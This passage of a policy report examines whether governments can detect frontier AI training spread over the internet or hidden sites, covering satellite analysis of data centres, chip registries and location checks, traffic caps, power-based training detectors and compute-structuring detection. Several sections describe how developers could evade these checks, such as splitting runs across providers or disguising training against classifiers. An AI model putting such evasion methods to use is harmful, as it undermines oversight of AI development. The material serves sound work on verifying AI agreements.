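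Training quality would suffer as more groups joined. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight groups instead of one needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need six times as much as one group. That estimate extrapolates far beyond experiments with eight groups. The increase could also be smaller, because the 2.4-billion-parameter model described earlier needed only about a quarter more compute with eight copies. At that rate, 10,000 groups would need a little under three times as much.

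The harder problem is getting enough chips. About 15.7 million H100-equivalents existed when Epoch AI wrote, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them, so plenty of computing power was theoretically available. To judge how much of it a network could attract, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects:

- *Folding@home* let volunteers donate computer time to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which over a hundred days comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A real training run would get less, since chips never train at full speed, and Kryś and colleagues caution that training is a very different kind of work.
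- *Bitcoin* pays people to run specialised machines. Epoch AI values this equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The first figure is well below Grok 4's compute and the second is six times as large. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their fast growth could last three to six years. At its own growth rate of 20-fold a year, however, runs would become 50 times larger in only about 16 months and 5,000 times larger in under three years. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 16 times the Bitcoin figure. The main reason to doubt that internet training will catch up this decade is therefore the supply of chips.

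### The runs since then

A year later, training over the internet has not kept to the trend. Twentyfold growth from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B appears to be the largest run published since the forecast, and its compute is within the range Epoch AI had already given. The table adds two runs from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, with compute calculated from the 6ND formula.

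| Run | Date | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 20,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 100,000 times as much |

The Pluralis runs are small, and the company describes the last one as a test of its system. But they split the model itself among contributors, so nobody needs hardware that can hold a complete copy. Pluralis had earlier called this kind of training over slow links "an unsolved research challenge". Solving it would let people contribute ordinary gaming cards, which are far more numerous than eight-GPU servers.

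The largest known frontier run hasn't grown either. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, so the gap is about the same. Companies may have trained larger models without saying so. But the gap to some leading models is smaller. Anthropic's disclosure implies that some frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or at most about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B. Internet projects would still need training methods as good as Anthropic's to get similar results from the same compute.

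Rules can also fail well before internet training reaches the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if regulators can only watch large data centres, they can't control models small enough to train over the internet. The limit for internet training is now around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, it would reach that threshold in a year.

### The developers' reply

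Pluralis thinks forecasts like Epoch AI's underestimate how much computing power people will contribute if they are paid. Its founder, Alexander Long, argued in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that networks of paid contributors could gather orders of magnitude more computing power than any single organisation.

In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long accepts that training over the internet may be less efficient, but argues that assembling the most computing power matters more than keeping the price down. Customers can easily switch to the best model, so its developer can spread a high training cost over heavy use. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, a seventieth as much.

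This comparison is already out of date, since the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of now has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. It is also misleading, because mining machines can't train a model. A training network would have to attract AI hardware, which costs far more per watt. At the price of Microsoft's Atlanta site, the $30 billion invested in Bitcoin equipment would buy about 960,000 H100-equivalents, only a quarter more than that one site holds.

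Paying contributors is another difficulty. Bitcoin automatically gives miners new coins, which they can sell at once, but a training network has to persuade contributors that an unfinished model will be worth something. Long suggests starting with small, specialised models that are useful on their own. Investors have funded early experiments. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, roughly the cost of one 10²⁶ FLOP run at $2 per GPU-hour.

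Long's argument shows that the limit on internet training is economic rather than physical. If a network could pay contributors as reliably as Bitcoin does, Epoch AI's higher estimate would become plausible. But leading companies, which already have the chips, could copy any technical advance that made this possible.

### Who would choose to spread a run out

A single cluster is usually cheaper to use than the same chips in many places. Long links can fail, the software for scattered sites is more complicated, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. A single cluster is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for scattered sites, while scattered sites can't run a new method that needs fast links everywhere. Developers therefore have reason to spread out only if power is short, other people donate or share their hardware,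 or a rule makes a large cluster costly to own.

Power shortages explain why Google and Microsoft are linking data centres. In the US, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, and utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Waiting more than four years is much worse than paying a few percent extra for fibre. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and link them only when they have to. One planned campus in Wyoming could eventually reach 10 gigawatts.

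Projects like Covenant-72B spread training out because their organisers don't have a large cluster and rely on donated hardware. Big companies also spread training out for practical reasons, and neither group has much need to hide it.

A developer trying to avoid a rule has an additional reason to spread out training, because it makes the run harder to find. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which someone divides a run into smaller jobs so that no single cloud company sees its full size. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that developers could also arrange their own hardware to evade registration and monitoring. He recommends countermeasures including chip tracking.

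Extra cost alone probably wouldn't stop a rich developer. Covenant-72B's chips ran at less than 25% of their peak speed, compared with about 40% for a good single cluster, and training with eight copies of a model may take a quarter more compute. Together these losses would double the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run from about $140 million to $280 million. For comparison, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in half a year. But the developer would also need twice as many chip-hours, and someone would have to sell or rent it the chips. As Kryś and colleagues emphasise, low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce how many a run needs, so export controls still matter.

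Reinforcement learning tolerates slow links better than pretraining does, so it could make spreading training across sites cheaper. Transformer notes that it might also remove the need for the large sites and fibre projects that make multi-site training easy to track. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers didn't yet understand reinforcement learning well enough to be sure.

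### The missing experiment

The evidence on model quality comes from much smaller runs than the ones regulators care about. Douillard reports that small models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 64.1% on average across benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for those trained in the ordinary way. Covenant-72B was larger, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons with centrally trained models aren't fully controlled.

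Developers could settle much of the argument by training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP over slow links, training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, and publishing a comparison of the losses. This size isn't extreme by current standards, since Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, the single-cluster run would cost about $14 million and the slow-link run perhaps twice that.

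The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training implies that if spreading out a run raised its loss by 1%, the developer would need about a quarter more compute to make up the difference. Many developers would gladly accept that to avoid a long wait for power. If the loss rose by 5%, they would need nearly three times the compute of an ordinary run, and few would accept that unless they had no other way to train.

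## What can be seen from outside

However a developer arranges a training run, the chips have to sit in buildings that draw electricity and give off heat. The case for monitoring clusters depends on outsiders being able to find all of these buildings. They can probably find the largest ones. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres and will need about as much electricity as Seattle. Epoch AI argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project are misleading, because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret. But a dangerous model may not need a site nearly that large.

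### Signs of a large data centre

A large data centre needs a substation, where transformers step down high-voltage power from the grid. Most sites also have rows of diesel generators for backup, and some have their own gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows how analysts can use these signs at Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis. The local utility had announced that one substation would supply 150 megawatts. Satellite images showed another of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts, and the utility's later figures matched this estimate.

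Power equipment gives only an upper limit on what a site is running. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. A substation may also serve a neighbouring factory, and in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be out of sight inside a building.

Cooling equipment is a better guide to the number of chips. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs gives off more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack. The cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where an analyst with a sharp satellite image can count the fans. But some buildings have no visible fans, including Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. An operator could also release hot water into a river instead of using fans, although US law regulates this.

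Ordinary satellite photographs rarely show whether a finished building is in use. Thermal cameras might do better. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends studying how well such images work on data centres. Thermal images could show that a building is giving off heat, but many factories do that too.

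Permits often provide the earliest evidence. US data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the generators and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name. The data firm Cleanview found from public records that Amazon was planning a 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant for a data centre in West Texas. Cleanview linked the project to Amazon in a few hours, and Amazon later confirmed it. But many local governments don't publish permits, and developers don't always follow them. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15.

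Construction also involves a lot of people. About 3,000 people from several companies were working at Abilene in July 2025, and it would be hard to vet them all. Such projects usually take about two years, which gives outsiders plenty of warning, but xAI reportedly built Colossus in 122 days.

Chip sales records show who first bought the chips but not who ends up using them. The user can be unclear even at a site that analysts have studied closely. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes ByteDance as only "possibly" owning and using the chips at a 221-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia.

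Satellite images are particularly good for exposing exaggeration. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Fermi America's website described the first stage of construction as finished, but Cleanview found that the company had not begun any of its data-centre buildings. In both cases the company wanted attention and analysts knew where to look, neither of which would be true of a secret site.

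### Epoch AI's database

The best public evidence on how well these signs work is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. In early December 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power for computing equipment, excluding cooling). Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. In September the figures were 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

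Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers get from a photograph to a number of chips. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. If they don't know which chips a building contains, they assume it has the chips the owner was buying about three months before it opened.

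One estimate put the cooling capacity of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, at 210.5 megawatts, based on a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The water flow in a permit document implies about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 100 megawatts would therefore usually have between about 70 and 140. That is accurate enough to tell a huge site from a medium-sized one. But the accuracy check wasn't fully independent, because the researchers had adjusted their model to fit the same reference data. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the formula for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, and the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

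The missing 54% of the world's capacity isn't necessarily hidden. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and in the US it generally includes only those that will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. Public information is also scarcer in some countries. Only three of the 86 sites in September were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*.

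A more important limitation is that Epoch AI mostly learns of sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. Its researchers found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading about them in the news, and recognised them because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The database is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site once they know about it, but it is little help in estimating how many sites they would find if the owners kept quiet.

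### Estimating a Huawei site from space

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful example of the method outside the United States. Huawei had announced the project, so the challenge was to work out what it contained. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe the steps:

1. *Choose the buildings.* The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling at all, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four complete buildings in the other two zones.
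2. *Estimate the power.* The cooling equipment on the four buildings implied 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI compared this with the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports.
3. *Check which buildings are running.* One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns between the moments at which the satellite records each colour. These and other signs suggested that three of the four buildings were in use.
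4. *Allow for empty racks.* Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. This reduces 286 megawatts to about 217, of which the three running buildings account for 170.
5. *Work out the chips.* Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay for installation, suggested 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s.

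The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the H100's realistic training speed, the site could finish at least one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, and perhaps almost five. The occupancy rate and the chip types came from documents and sales estimates rather than images, so an owner could most easily mislead outsiders about those two.

Workers began clearing land for the Horinger data centre in China in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so outsiders had plenty of warning. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest in the world, now has about 18 times as much computing capacity.

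### How large a site a run needs

The 29,000 H100s needed for a hundred-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including networking, or 40 megawatts of IT power in total. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20–40%. The table compares runs of different sizes with Colossus 2, which has 1,246 megawatts of IT power.

| Hundred-day run | H100s | IT power | Share of Colossus 2's power |
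|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the estimate for Grok 4) | 145,000 | 200 megawatts | 16% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, split among eight sites | 3,600 per site | 5 megawatts per site | 0.4% per site |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 0.3% |

Only the run in the first row would need a site above 100 megawatts, the size at which Epoch AI usually starts tracking sites in the US. Newer chips reduce the power needed further. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same hardware would need about 25 megawatts. On the less efficient chips at Horinger, it would need about 60 megawatts.

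A 40-megawatt site wouldn't stand out. More than 1,300 data centres operate in the United States, and only about 100 can draw 100 megawatts or more, according to Cleanview figures in CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* puts total US capacity at 65 gigawatts, an average of about 50 megawatts per site.

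A developer might not need a separate building. Khazna's data centre in Ajman will have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and one hall could power a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who rented that hall would be training inside a well-known data centre. Satellite studies include the site, but they would reveal nothing about the run.

The supply of chips is also large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the leading AI developers probably used less than half of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the stock may now exceed 40 million. The 54% outside Epoch AI's database would then be more than 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 700 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of these chips are surely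 doing ordinary work in buildings that nobody is hiding, but an auditor can't confirm that from satellite images.

### Finding smaller sites

Commercial trackers already follow many smaller data centres. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model covering 5,000 facilities worldwide, using property records, permits, power use and satellite images. An openly built 40-megawatt site would probably appear in it, though an analyst might not be able to tell whether the site contained accelerators.

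Spending can also reveal a site. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including the chips, so a 40-megawatt site would cost about $1.5 billion and a 4-megawatt site about $150 million. Spending $1.5 billion would be hard to hide from lenders and tax authorities, but $150 million is ordinary for an industrial project.

Tracking chips from the factory would avoid the need to find the buildings that house them, but it requires extremely accurate records. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are only about 0.15% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025. Smuggling can easily involve more chips than that. NBC News reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. At $30,000 each, that sum would buy more than 80,000 H100s, almost enough for three such runs. ChinaTalk's *How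 Much Compute Does China Have?* says the US government can't know how China is using computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would make suppliers identify their customers.

If large clusters had to be registered, owning an unregistered one would itself be illegal, so an inspector wouldn't have to prove that the owner was training a model. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a registry for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could get around this plan by secretly collecting thousands of chips, keeping them in groups below the limit, and training over the internet.

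MIRI's solution is a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the original rule, an unregistered group could have contained about 50 A100s, an older chip that is roughly a third as fast as the H100 but comes in a version with the same amount of memory. The new limit allows only 16 of that version. Reducing each group's memory makes it harder to fit a copy of a large model into it. MIRI's simulations suggest that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many groups.

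Such a run would need tens of thousands of groups, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI expects some technicians would talk, since the agreement would reward and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors who found one group might also trace its network traffic to the others, although the developer could disguise the connections. MIRI therefore thinks the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

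That conclusion is a judgement, not a measured detection rate, and it assumes that governments have already located the great majority of existing chips. It also applies only to a run spread very thinly. A developer with 2,900 unregistered H100s could put them all in one 4-megawatt building and employ far fewer people, but a single inspection could then reveal everything.

A narrower US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create a whistleblower programme to encourage people to report chip smuggling to China. The Senate passed it without objection in May 2026, as Fang (2026) reports in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*.

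### Location checks built into chips

Location checks could help keep a registry accurate. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied its key.

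This method can check roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is doing. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says the method has worked in demonstrations on H100s.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require such checks on advanced chips that companies export. Eight House members introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would also require chipmakers to report signs that their products had reached forbidden buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Exporters could carry out the checks with special hardware or with software that runs on existing chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and in July 2026 senators were planning to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of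 Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), though the plans were still changing.

Opponents worry about security and reliability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that nobody can provide such proof without deploying the technology.

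Even a reliable check would miss some chips. New hardware wouldn't help with the millions already in use, and an owner who wanted to avoid the check could disconnect a chip or refuse to install the software. A chip that stopped replying would look suspicious, but inspectors would know only roughly where it had last been.

### A blind test

An experiment could show how small an AI site outsiders can find. Electricity companies could supply a list of sites of about 4, 40 and 400 megawatts, including some in converted warehouses and rented halls. Analysts who hadn't seen the list would search a given region on a fixed budget. On current evidence, they would probably find nearly all the 400-megawatt sites and few of the 4-megawatt ones. The result for 40 megawatts is harder to predict, and it matters most for laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

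If analysts found all 30 sites of a given size, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was above 90%. False alarms would also matter, because wrongly flagging 5% of the roughly 1,200 US data centres below 100 megawatts would send inspectors to about 60 sites.

A harder version of the test would include sites that their builders had tried to hide, since the owners of well-known data centres have had little reason to hide them. The organisers should also record how long analysts took to find each site. If analysts needed more than a hundred days after a site opened, the developer could already have finished training.

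## Whether an auditor can tell what a cluster is doing

Finding a data centre doesn't tell an auditor whether its chips are training a model, serving customers or running experiments. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an auditor at a known site has to confirm both that the developer has described its declared work accurately and that the chips do nothing else.

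### Traffic between groups of chips

Copies of a model exchange gradients during pretraining, which sends large amounts of data between the groups of chips that hold the copies, but they exchange nothing during inference. Traffic inside a group is heavy in both cases, so an auditor would measure only the traffic between groups to tell the two apart.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters:

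- In training, each group sends and receives 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step. With 10-second steps, that is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round to 10¹¹.
- In inference, each GPU produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs sends 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, which they round to 10⁶.

Training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between groups of accelerators as inference does. An auditor could set a limit on this traffic that is well above what inference needs but still far below what ordinary training needs.

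The limit works best on small groups, because inference traffic grows with the number of chips while gradient traffic depends on the size of the model. By the rough estimate given earlier, low-communication training would need 750 megabytes per second for a model this large. That is about 500 times what a 72-GPU group needs for inference, but only about four times the 200 megabytes per second that a 10,000-GPU group would need to serve text.

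Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who used the term "fixed set" for a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to network with other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) developed the idea further in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and just enough outside bandwidth to carry inference tokens.

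### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working test of such a limit. They used two servers with two A100 GPUs each, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server measured the traffic. A database collected the readings every 15 seconds and raised an alert if they passed a threshold.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (fine-tuning models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters) | 2–3 GB/s |
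| Low-communication training, synchronising every 500 steps | bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | about 10 kB/s |

One proposed data-rate limit is 1 MB/s. Video generation stayed below it because each clip takes so long to compute that the chips rarely send anything.

Low-communication training cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The system still flagged the training, because each exchange produced a burst of traffic far above anything in the inference tests.

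The limit can also act as a hard cap on the link. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary run would take about 116 days to send its 10 terabytes, compared with about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. The low-communication run would take about 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes. The cap would therefore make ordinary training impractical but slow this small low-communication run only about twentyfold.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many limitations. The most serious is that the monitoring software runs on the audited company's own machines, which makes it "trivially spoofable". Their four-GPU test is also a poor stand-in for a production cluster, where a single copy of a model may occupy dozens of chips across many servers. They didn't test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights. Their limit can't distinguish one model's inference from another's and doesn't restrict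 training that stays inside a single group.

Even genuine inference can exceed the 1 MB/s limit. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded it every time, although the auditor could allow for this by checking the weights on a trusted server first. A busier image service might also exceed it, so the limit would have to depend on the service.

Companies are working on sturdier versions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design, not yet built, that would cap each rack of 72 GPUs at 125 MB/s and send users' requests to racks at random, so that racks can't easily pass work to each other. It estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long, but an AI model produced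 that estimate. The design isn't meant to stop training of models small enough to fit in one rack.

Lucid Computing's cap is about 90 times what Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate a rack needs for text, because it leaves room for long prompts, images and other overhead. Choosing between the two figures would require measurements from real services.

### Telemetry and power readings

An auditor can also look for physical differences between training and inference. Training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference, and only training includes the optimiser's update.

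Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second samples correctly and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. When training ran on several GPUs at once, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised samples. It did worst against disguises by someone who had studied how it worked, catching 43–87% if it hadn't been trained on that disguise. The multi-GPU result is encouraging, since large runs always use many chips, but no server in the study had more than eight. All the results assume that the owner can't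 falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require tamper-proof counters in the chips.

An auditor's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Five seconds of data was enough to separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update, when the chip mostly waits for memory and draws less current. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%, so hiding a run this way would make it more expensive.

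Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe with a detector that learned only the declared work, which was inference and idling, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

With this approach, the auditor doesn't have to predict every disguise. But the auditor has to supervise the original recording closely, because a flawed one can cause the monitor to miss undeclared work without any warning. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with work known to be training. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If every GPU in a cluster of 100,000 had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the cluster would produce about 11,000 an hour. Even a correct alarm shows only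 that the work was undeclared, which could have an innocent explanation.

A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper and produce fewer alarms. In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange data at the same time, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this rhythm and wrote software to follow it as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

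The simulation may not match the largest runs. It assumed a rhythm of about one cycle per second, whereas A.X K1's training steps took about 50 seconds and DeepSeek-V3's about 20. Each step contains shorter cycles that a meter might pick up, but someone would have to check this on a real cluster. Other work with a regular cycle could also trigger the detector.

An auditor can learn much less from power readings about how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out. On A100s, the worst case was 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic, so the reading gave almost no protection. Letting the auditor re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced this to 5.9%.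 In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 5.9% would still be enough for two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days.

### Saved weights and re-running

Traffic and power readings can show that a chip seems to be training, but they can't show which model it is training or how much compute has gone into it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The chip can store this as a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data.
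2. The developer keeps detailed records of every training run, including its data, its code and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector reads the logs of a random sample of chips and asks the developer to show which run produced each snapshot.
4. The inspector re-runs short stretches of training to check that the records are genuine.

An inspector would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company used 2,900 of its 100,000 chips for a hundred days on a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips logged often enough, an inspector who checked 100 of them at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run.

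Connecting particular weights to a particular run would provide unusually strong evidence, but it would depend on security features that owners can't tamper with. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually give auditors the clearest view of how chips are used, but say these methods still face severe security problems. Some existing chips might need replacing.

A network tap, which copies or records the data passing along a cable, could work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would hash all the traffic on its cable and send the auditor only the hashes. The auditor could later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the original data to a separate, secure cluster.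 That cluster would re-run the work and check that the outputs matched, without showing the data to the auditor.

With 3,200 random checks, the auditor would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreported 0.1% of the records. Both sides could watch the device through optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other.

The tap is meant to stop a developer from getting the results of hidden work out of the building, so inspectors would also have to make sure that no other connections exist. It wouldn't detect the work directly. Re-running can be unreliable too, because the same model may give slightly different outputs on different hardware or in different batches. DeepSeek published software in 2026 that removes much of this variation, according to Cankaya and colleagues.

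Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts. A full system would cost more, because the developer would have to store all the traffic for as long as the rules required, and someone would have to build and guard the secure cluster. Other groups have built physical taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, but Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built their device.

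### One run split across several providers

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose pooling cloud companies' records to catch compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run among several providers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body.

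In the first of the method's two stages, each provider checks a job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. If all three exceed set thresholds, the job counts as training, and if only one or two do, it counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest a compute threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP for a single job when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, so that providers can still detect the parts of a divided run.

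The central body then adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Ten successive jobs of 10²⁵ FLOP each would reach 10²⁶ and trigger an inspection, even if each ran at a different provider.

Seferis and Fist argue that this method would also detect low-communication training, because a frontier model would still produce a lot of traffic after a 500-fold reduction, and the exchanges happen at regular intervals. They acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently.

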